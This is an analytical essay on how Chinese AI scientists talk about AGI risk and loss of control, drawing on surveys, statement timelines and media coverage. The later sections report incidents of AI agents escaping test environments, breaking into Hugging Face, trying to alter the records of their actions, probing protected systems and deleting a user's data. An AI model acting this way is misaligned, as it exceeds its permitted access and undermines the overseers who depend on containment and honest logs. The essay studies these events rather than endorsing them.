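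Zhu thinks the media have made this contrast too simple, and his own work shows why. He directs a state-backed programme to develop AGI, and he told Yuan that such a system must be able to perform unlimited tasks, find tasks for itself and make its own decisions on the basis of values. The second and third requirements would alarm people who fear loss of control, but they reassure Zhu because he thinks a machine guided by values is better than one driven by data. His institute's test for AGI measures values as well as abilities. He and Zeng both hope for machines with good values, but Zeng wants to stop superintelligence until someone can show how to make it safe, whereas Zhu is already building his agent, a simulated child called Tong Tong who started in a room of toys and now does household chores.

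Some of the disagreement about the danger of AGI may arise because scientists mean different things by the term. A translator's note to Yuan's article explains that the Chinese term, 通用人工智能, can also mean "general purpose" AI, and that Chinese writers usually use it for a broadly capable system, not one that thinks like a person. Geopolitechs adds that Chinese academics and companies often mean quite different things by it.

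### Stronger defences without slower progress

Huang's argument for building a better shield instead of blunting the spear makes sense if slowing down would mean giving up a lot, and he thinks it would. He has described AGI as a "guardian" and "expander" of human civilisation that could help people deal with climate change and overcome the limits of their bodies, and that would expand into space while people watched over the earth. A six-month pause would delay all of this, but working faster on defences would not.

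This works only if the defences keep up. Logogram finds that Huang's own academy has not been a major producer of safety research. Zhou's laboratory has, and Zhou speaks of moving from making AI safe to making safe AI, with safety built in from the start. But Logogram examined the main paper behind this slogan, on a model called SafeWork-R1, and found nothing in the model's training that was obviously different from the standard methods for leading language models. Zhang Bo has a more fundamental doubt about whether defences can keep up. If a machine needs some freedom to become intelligent, as he believes, then at some point making it more capable weakens the defences.

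### Dong Ting and the contest over definitions

Dong Ting (2025) offers a more suspicious explanation in *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?*, a China Daily article that Fu Ying's centre at Tsinghua reposted. Hinton told the World AI Conference in July 2025 that AI might soon surpass people and threaten their survival. Dong writes that listeners from China, the United States and Europe nodded gravely, then went home and competed as before. Dong asks why survival doesn't unite humanity if the threat is truly existential.

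Dong argues that the warnings have themselves become a form of competition. People can measure the effects of nuclear weapons and climate change, but nobody can prove whether the greatest risk from AI is unemployment, discrimination or a takeover by machines. Whoever persuades others to accept their definition of the risk therefore gains power over the rules. In Dong's account, Americans stress existential risk from the most advanced models, which makes Silicon Valley companies both the source of the danger and indispensable partners in controlling it. Europeans stress ethics, where they can build on their experience of regulating data. China presents AI safety as a global public good, which challenges Western dominance. Companies choose benchmarks that suit their products, and each profession warns about the harms it knows how to study.

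Dong still wants solid technical research and practical safeguards, and does not conclude that the dangers are imaginary. The article recommends letting different systems of governance compete and learn from one another, with no single agreement overriding the rest.

A simpler explanation is that each country gains by developing AI quickly while everyone shares the danger, so governments can agree completely about the risk and still race. Sheehan similarly writes that the closer powerful and dangerous systems seem, the greater the pressure to build them first.

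Dong's sorting by country explains the scientists' behavior poorly. Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin and Zeng signed warnings of existential risk at Oxford and Beijing, though Dong classes existential risk as the American definition. The Chinese state has also departed from the definition Dong assigns to it. Sheehan and Singer saw growing concern about loss of control in the second version of the national framework, which came out in the same month as Dong's article. MIRI records that Xi has since called for measures against loss of control.

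One piece of evidence does favour Dong. In July 2024 Zhou's laboratory and a group of policy advisers released a report called "AI Safety as Global Public Goods". Two months later the IDAIS participants met in Venice and issued a statement with almost the same title. A framing Dong regards as Chinese seems to have become the heading of an international text, which no longer used the word "existential". But the participants still warned of catastrophe, and Western scientists signed too, so any Chinese influence was more on the title than on the description of the danger.

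Dong's point about professions fits individuals better. Zhu, who favours small data and new algorithms, says that computing power is overrated. Yao, a theorist, is concerned about the lack of theoretical guarantees, and Zhang Bo holds a post at RealAI. These matches suggest that scientists' work may shape their views, but people also choose work that suits their beliefs. In 2015, three years before his academy existed, Huang was already writing about machines that surpass the brain. Dong writes about states, companies and professions, and offers no evidence about why any particular scientist signed.

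### What the surveys can show

A good survey of Chinese AI researchers would settle much of this. The largest recent survey of the field, *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), received 4,260 usable responses in June and July 2024 from people who had posted AI papers online. Respondents answered an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The most common answer was malicious use, at 11 percent. Only 3 percent named existential risk, and another 4 percent named alignment and control.

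About 300 of the respondents worked in China. The questionnaire was only in English, and fewer than one in twelve of the people invited completed it, so the overall result says little about Chinese researchers in particular. It does provide a useful baseline. If most AI researchers everywhere worry first about misuse and false information, a Chinese scientist who does the same is behaving like a normal member of the profession and needs no special explanation from politics. The signatories would then be the unusual ones, as their counterparts are in other countries. (The question asked for one worry, so it does not show that the other 97 percent think extinction impossible.)

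The evidence from inside China is older. In November 2025, Daniel Fu called scepticism about large models the prevailing view among Chinese experts. The survey he cited as the latest data was evidently *Whether We Can and Should Develop Strong AI* (Zeng and Sun, 2023). It was published in March of that year, before China had a chatbot of its own, as Fu acknowledges. The survey covered "strong AI", meaning anything from human-level systems to superintelligence. Of the students and scholars who answered, 76 percent thought people could build it, though most did not expect it before 2050.

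A month later Zeng's research centres asked the public about the pause letter, which he had signed. The Center for Long-term Artificial Intelligence's *Voices from China on "Pause Giant AI Experiments"* (2023) describes an anonymous online survey of 566 people, 92 percent of whom already knew about giant AI models. Just over a quarter supported the proposed pause, but 91 percent wanted a mandatory framework of ethics, safety and governance for large models used in social services.

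The fullest survey of opinion on extinction is by Corvino and Li (2024), in *Survey*. In April 2024 they questioned 510 students at Tsinghua and 518 at Peking University, through online forums open only to students there. The students ranked misaligned AI last among possible causes of human extinction, behind nuclear war, natural disasters, climate change and pandemics. AI also came last in the American poll on which Corvino and Li modelled the question, so the result is less distinctively Chinese than it may seem. Forty-three percent of the students opposed a pause of at least six months and 35 percent supported one, whereas a majority of Americans supported one in similar polls.

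| Survey | Sample and date | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for Long-term Artificial Intelligence | 566 people across China, to 4 April 2023 | Pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months? | 27% in favour |
| Corvino and Li | 1,028 students at two elite universities, April 2024 | Will AI do more good than harm for society? | 80% agreed, 7% disagreed |
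| Corvino and Li | The same students | Could AI threaten the existence of the human race? | 17% agreed, 64% disagreed |
| O'Donovan and colleagues | 4,260 AI researchers worldwide, June–July 2024 | "What one thing most worries you about AI?" | 3% existential risk |
| KPMG, in The New York Times | Public in 47 countries, 2025 | Do the benefits of AI outweigh its risks? | Yes: 69% in China, 35% in the United States |

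The students may not have answered entirely frankly. Truex (2025), in *What We Know About Public Opinion in China*, writes that researchers have long had trouble finding representative samples there and getting people to say what they really believe. But the students do not seem to have been very afraid to speak openly, since the AI risk they most often ranked first was surveillance, an awkward subject in China.

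Even frank answers from the public would be weak evidence about scientists. KPMG asked people to weigh the benefits against the risks overall, and someone who expects great benefits can also think there is a small chance of disaster. Experts and laypeople can also differ widely on that balance. O'Donovan and colleagues found that 87 percent of AI researchers thought the benefits at least matched the risks, compared with 57 percent of the British public in an earlier poll. In an online discussion of his survey, Corvino warned that Chinese citizens' views need not correlate strongly with the party's. The same is true of citizens and scientists. Half of the students in his survey were at Tsinghua, where Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Xue and Fu all work, but the students' answers were a poor guide to what those four say about extinction.

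## Evidence that separates the explanations

A survey can show what scientists think on average, but not why one person sounds alarmed in one place and calm in another. To find out why, it helps to predict where a warning would be weaker under each explanation.

If censorship is the cause, the warning should be weakest where the state controls the outlet most closely, on CCTV and in People's Daily, and stronger in a lecture that no editor handles. The gap between what scientists say at home and abroad should also narrow when the leadership starts using the same language, because repeating it is then safe. If scientists tailor the message to their audience, it shouldn't matter who owns the outlet. An economic planner would get the mild version in a seminar as well as in a party newspaper, and a foreigner would get the strong version even from Xinhua. If the scientists really disagree, the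 differences should be between scientists, each of whom says much the same thing everywhere, or between a signed statement and what the signatory says both at home and abroad.

### An invented example

As an invented example, suppose one scientist mentions loss of control in 8 of 10 statements to foreign audiences, 3 of 10 statements in state media and 7 of 10 lectures to Chinese audiences.

The gap between foreign audiences and state media is 50 percentage points. Only 10 of those points come from switching from foreign to Chinese listeners in a lecture hall. The other 40 appear when the audience is still Chinese but the scientist's words pass through an editor. The outlet therefore seems to matter more than the listeners' nationality, which favours censorship as the explanation. The other explanations would produce different counts, which, like these, are invented and out of ten.

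| Explanation | Abroad | State media | Chinese lectures | After the leadership adopts the warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editors or officials cut the warning | 8 | 3 | 7 | State media rises |
| The scientist is afraid to give it anywhere in China | 8 | 3 | 3 | Both Chinese figures rise |
| The scientist tailors it to Chinese listeners | 8 | 3 | 3 | Little change |
| The scientist holds a milder view than the statements he signs | 3 | 3 | 3 | Little change |
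| The gap is small | 8 | 8 | 7 | Little change |

Fear and tailoring produce the same counts if the scientist is cautious with every Chinese audience. Only the last column separates them, and it does so weakly, because officials are also keener to hear about loss of control once the president talks about it. A scientist who tailors might then mention it more often too.

The 8–3–7 pattern has other possible causes. People who attend lectures on AI are often computer scientists, while newspaper readers include officials and the general public, so the scientist may be adjusting to the audience's expertise rather than to an editor. The newspaper interviews may be short, with questions about jobs. The lectures may all date from 2026 and the interviews from 2023. The pattern could also be due to chance. If the scientist were equally likely to name loss of control in lectures and in state media,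 a difference as large as 7 of 10 against 3 of 10 would still occur about 18 percent of the time, according to Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small counts. With the same proportions in a larger sample, 28 of 40 against 12 of 40, it would occur less than once in a thousand times. The real record has only one or two pairs of statements for each person.

The explanations can also combine. A scientist may sign a statement slightly stronger than his own view, leave out Chinese companies when he speaks to officials, and then have an editor cut another sentence. Chinese viewers could also hear a milder debate without any scientist changing his message, if television producers mostly invited scientists who weren't alarmed.

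Tone may also soften most between a signed text and the signatory's own speech. Silicon UK reported that Fu Ying told an international panel in Paris in February 2025 that US-China relations were "falling in the wrong direction". She also said that the safety report Yoshua Bengio had worked on was more than 400 pages long in Chinese and that she had not finished it. By then she had signed two warnings of catastrophe with him. She was speaking to foreigners and no Chinese editor was involved, so neither state control of the outlet nor tailoring for Chinese listeners explains her milder tone. A real difference of view might explain it, but a former vice minister may also feel bound by official positions wherever she speaks.

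### Which came first

China first included an explicit loss-of-control scenario in an official AI safety framework in September 2024, according to CNA. If scientists had been waiting for permission, their warnings at home should have started after that.

| Warning given in China | Date | Compared with September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Huang Tiejun and co-authors, journal article | 2021 | Before |
| Zhang Bo, speech in Wuzhen | 2022 | Before |
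| Zeng Yi, Global Times website | 2023 | Before |
| Andrew Yao, World AI Conference | July 2024 | Before |
| Zheng Nanning, World AI Conference | July 2025 | After |
| Zeng Yi, People's Daily | January 2026 | After |
| Xue Lan, People's Daily | July 2026 | After |

Four of the seven warnings came before the framework, including Yao's remark that people would "be eliminated" if they did nothing, so these scientists evidently did not need the framework to speak. But the venue seems to have changed. The earlier warnings mostly appeared in a journal or at conferences, and the two long interviews in the party's main newspaper came only in 2026. The official line may therefore have had more effect on how prominently a warning could appear than on whether a scientist could give it. Zeng's 2023 piece is a partial exception, because it appeared in the Global Times, which belongs to People's Daily.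 Editors may also have become more interested because AI had become more capable. The seven warnings are well-known cases, not a sample.

Zheng's case shows the limits of the test. He gave his public warning three months after briefing the Politburo and two months before the second version of the framework sharpened its account of the same danger. He may have felt safe speaking because he had seen how the leaders reacted, or the leaders may have learned about the danger from people like him. The same problem arises with Xue, who chaired the body that wrote the 2021 norms on human control. A scientist who helps write the official line will often agree with it, whether his view or the line came first.

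A change in the other direction makes a better test. Singer and colleagues write that after DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, China increasingly treated AI as a key engine of economic growth. If scientists took their cue from the leadership, they should have become quieter about risk that year. Yao's cheerful speech in Paris and Zhang Ya-Qin's editorial fit that prediction, but Yao's warning about "existential risks" in June and Zheng's in July do not. Concordia AI also counted 16 forums on AI safety and governance at that year's World AI Conference, up from 15 the year before.

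### The break-in at Hugging Face

The incidents of 2026 gave scientists in every country the same event to explain. *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack* (Cameron, 2026) reported OpenAI's admission about Hugging Face on 22 July. Later investigations found that OpenAI had launched about 1,200 agents, according to ChinaTalk's *China on the Hugging Face Incident*. At least a fifth of them had shown an interest in altering the records of their actions.

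Zeng explained the break-in to Chinese television viewers on 27 September. CCTV News had published a report under the same headline a day before the Qingzhou station posted its item, and quoted him several times. He said agents learn underhand methods from human behaviour on the internet, and people had not taught them well enough which methods are wrong. He said the agent had not meant to hurt anyone, but its way of solving the problem was unacceptable, and this was "the real risk" of AI. He warned viewers that an agent might break into their own computers or phones if it thought the answer was there. He thinks whether people lose control still depends on how well they guard against the danger.

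Zeng had been blunter on 4 July, before the break-in became public. At the World Peace Forum in Beijing, he said that the risk of AI replacing people and causing human extinction had always existed, and that people must never forget their responsibility to control it. Foreign diplomats and scholars attend the forum, but the Chinese news site Guancha put the remark in its headline, *曾毅：AI取代人类，并导致人类灭绝的风险一直存在* (2026). So in 2026 Zeng spoke of extinction at a forum, loss of control in People's Daily and a specific kind of misbehaviour on CCTV's news service.

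That looks like a warning fading as state control increases, but CCTV was asking about one break-in, which would also explain the focus on break-ins. Its producers also quoted Bengio's statement to the UN Security Council that the risk of losing control was moving from theory to reality, so they were not withholding strong warnings from viewers, although this one came from a foreigner. They also interviewed Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Fu's centre, who said that people could now investigate real cases of risks they used to study through imagined scenarios.

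A milder item from CCTV's website circulated the same day. Yangcheng Evening News' *AI失控不代表其产生自主意识* (2026) ("AI losing control does not mean it has developed a consciousness of its own") quotes unnamed experts who said the agents were only carrying out an assigned task. Zeng said much the same about the agents' intentions, and the IDAIS participants do not claim that a dangerous system must be conscious. Chinese readers may still find the item reassuring, because Huang and Zhang Bo have both linked loss of control to machine consciousness.

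Zhang HongJiang, who signed the first three IDAIS statements, gave a foreign audience nearly the same diagnosis as Zeng. At a forum in Singapore on 24 September he called the incident "quite shocking", according to Lianhe Zaobao's *AI失控风险浮现 专家吁建立多层防线加强跨国合作* (2026). He said a model without malice might do damage to finish a task. He did not expect countries or companies to restrain themselves, and wanted an international mechanism that puts safety above competition. He added that nobody yet knows how serious an accident must be before one country has to tell another. His remarks and Zeng's are close in time and content, but they come from two people, so they don't show that either would say the same thing to both audiences.

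Xue told People's Daily at the end of July that loss of control had "already begun to emerge". He may have meant the break-in, though the interview could have taken place before OpenAI's admission. The reactions of Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin and Fu have not been checked, so they may have commented.

Chinese engineers outside this group mostly treated the break-in as a security problem. ChinaTalk quotes Zhou Hongyi, a co-founder of the security company Qihoo 360, who wrote that a human hacker gives up after several hundred failures, but an agent can fail ten thousand times and succeed once. He wanted hard limits on agents' running time, computing power and network access. Huang Wenhong, a researcher at a government institute that belongs to CnAISDA, advised treating every agent as a potential insider threat.

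Agent safety was a prominent subject at a national computing conference in October, which Li Xinling (2026) covered for China Youth Daily in *自主性不断增强 AI智能体如何守住安全边界* ("As AI agents grow more autonomous, how can they stay within safe limits?"). Xu Ke of Tsinghua described a student who told an agent to reproduce a software flaw inside an isolated environment. The agent instead tried to do so on the student's work computer and deleted all the data. Wei Tao, a vice president of the technology company Ant Group, said he never worried about agents being wicked, because he found them clever but naive and easy to mislead. One speaker proposed that AI should never rewrite its final goals, approve its own evolution, expand its own resources or widen its own permissions. The rules on evolution and resources closely resemble the first two Beijing red lines, and the newspaper that published them is state-run.

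Hu Xia of Zhou Bowen's laboratory divided the risks of agents into those that arise inside the system, such as hallucination, and those that come from using it for attacks or in dangerous fields. Xi Jinping had told officials in July to watch both "intrinsic and derivative risks", as Reuters put it. Hu's categories are much the same, but Zhou was already talking about "endogenous" *anquan* in 2025, so the laboratory may not have taken its vocabulary from Xi.

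State media accepted the danger of losing control of AI but attacked proposals to slow its development. CNA reported that when Dario Amodei and other American executives called for slower development in mid-September, China Daily described the calls as a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance, and the Global Times called them a "Cold War playbook". Two weeks earlier, Wang Lihong, a senior official at the cyberspace regulator, had urged vigilance about models that escape test environments and attack outside systems. From then on, a Chinese scientist could safely warn about loss of control, but one who called for a slowdown would be agreeing with people whom state newspapers had denounced.

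### When the agents are Chinese

Because the companies were American, Chinese censors had little reason to hide the break-in. Incidents involving Chinese systems are a harder test. In August, according to CNA, researchers said that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, had bypassed a British government test environment. In October, an informal group of researchers found agents on Tencent's cloud trying to find out which entrance to Chengdu Zoo most visitors use. Thorbecke's *Rogue Chinese AI really wants to go to the zoo* reports that the agents tried to get round a mapping service's defences and probed protected systems, though the researchers found no evidence that they got into private ones. Tencent confirmed the "unintended web-browsing behaviour" on X, which China blocks, but may have said the same elsewhere in Chinese.

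On 11 October CCTV published a survey of recent incidents, *从失控入侵到擅自行动，人工智能为何频频“闯祸”？* (2026) ("From runaway intrusions to unauthorised actions, why does AI keep causing trouble?"). The reporters described OpenAI's agents, British tests and suspected AI attacks on South Korean banks. For China they listed face-swapping fraud and AI-generated rumours, but did not mention Kimi K3. The omission is consistent with editors protecting Chinese companies, though it could have many other causes. The reporters also quoted Cheng Ying, an engineer at a state research institute, who criticised existing safeguards fairly directly, saying that advance registration and isolated test environments no longer suit powerful agents. Xu's story about the deleted data suggests that a scientist can also describe an accident in China, at least if the report doesn't name the agent's developer.

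Some Chinese executives appear to see the danger differently, whatever the outlet. Eric Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairs, wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to encounter the risks Americans were debating, and said that developers "may need to speed up their pace" to feel them too. The Korea Times' *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026) quotes him and a DeepSeek paper, co-written by the company's founder, that calls agents' behaviour "untrustworthy". Chan (2026), in *China is scared of AI*, argues that Chinese companies have less computing power and so believe that runaway self-improvement is still a long way off. His generalisation is about political leaders and company founders, not the scientists who signed the IDAIS statements. It suggests why a founder and a signatory might sincerely disagree.

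### What the laboratories do

Research takes more effort than talk, so what scientists do might show whether they mean what they say. Zhou's Shanghai AI Laboratory has the best record. Concordia AI reported that in July 2025 the laboratory's researchers published tests of 18 leading models for signs that they had reached the laboratory's own red lines or early warning levels. The risks included cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, manipulation and collusion between systems. The laboratory also has a project on formally verifying code written by AI, which is relevant to Yao's worry about the lack of theoretical guarantees. But Logogram finds that much of its other "SafeWork" research deals with hallucinations or the efficient use of computing power and has less to do with severe risks.

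The comparison with Huang's Beijing academy suggests that strong public warnings are a poor guide to how much safety research a scientist's institution does. Huang signed the pause letter and a warning of existential risk, but his academy is not a major producer of safety research. Zhou's laboratory does far more safety research, though he appears on none of the first four lists of signatories. A search found no figures for safety spending at either institution, so outsiders can't compare their spending with the third that IDAIS demanded or Zhang Ya-Qin's 10 percent. Industry insiders told CCTV in October 2026 that investment in safety lagged far behind research and applications across the field.

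Despite its lack of staff and budget, CnAISDA has given a platform to Chinese companies' voluntary safety commitments. Concordia AI reports that five more companies joined the original 17 in July 2025, which supports the commenter who denied that DeepSeek had dropped out. The organisers also published 43 examples of how companies carry out the commitments, but Concordia AI found them rather generic. In the same revision, the organisers removed a reference to research on AI agents, a year before agents broke into Hugging Face.

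Disclosure, another kind of conduct, is weak among Chinese companies. Many withhold details of their internal safety tests and have no policy to protect whistleblowers, according to Colville's *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity*. Scientists and executives from Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, signed the Beijing and Venice statements. The company published a list of software flaws its model had found, but later removed the list from its site and said future findings would go through state databases. Chinese rules require companies to report serious incidents to the authorities, but not to the public.

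These facts are weak evidence of whether the scientists are sincere. The director of a state-backed laboratory may not control its budget, and a scientist who cares mainly about prestige could still fund good research. Some of the most useful conduct may also be out of public view. Before the 2025 conference, Yao joined Geoffrey Hinton at a meeting with Shanghai's party secretary, a member of the Politburo. The official account mentions safety but not which dangers they discussed.

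### What would settle it

The most useful evidence would be an archive of complete interviews, with the recording, the interviewer's questions and the published version of each. If Yao mentions human control on the recording but the published version omits it, someone cut it. If he never mentions it even when asked about the dangers, it becomes more likely that he censored himself, tailored his answer to the audience or holds a milder view. Two people who don't know where each interview appeared could separately code which danger the scientist names, what remedy he or she proposes and whom he or she blames. To show whether outlets prefer less worried scientists, the archive would also have to include some who never signed a public statement on AI risk, such as Gao Wen and Zhu Songchun.

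Leaked editorial instructions would be more direct evidence of censorship, especially if they were dated. An order in September 2026 to report loss of control but avoid calls for a slowdown would explain a lot. Without a leak, someone could check whether Zeng still tells Chinese readers that slowing down would be better. If he keeps warning them about the danger after mid-September but calls for a slowdown only abroad, censorship or self-censorship becomes more plausible.

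An anonymous survey in Chinese could show what researchers believe, and a list experiment would protect those afraid to answer directly. But a list experiment with 300 respondents, about as many as O'Donovan and colleagues had in China, would have a margin of error of roughly 20 percentage points, assuming the number of statements people agree with has a standard deviation of 0.9. Reducing that margin to 5 points would take about 5,000 respondents.
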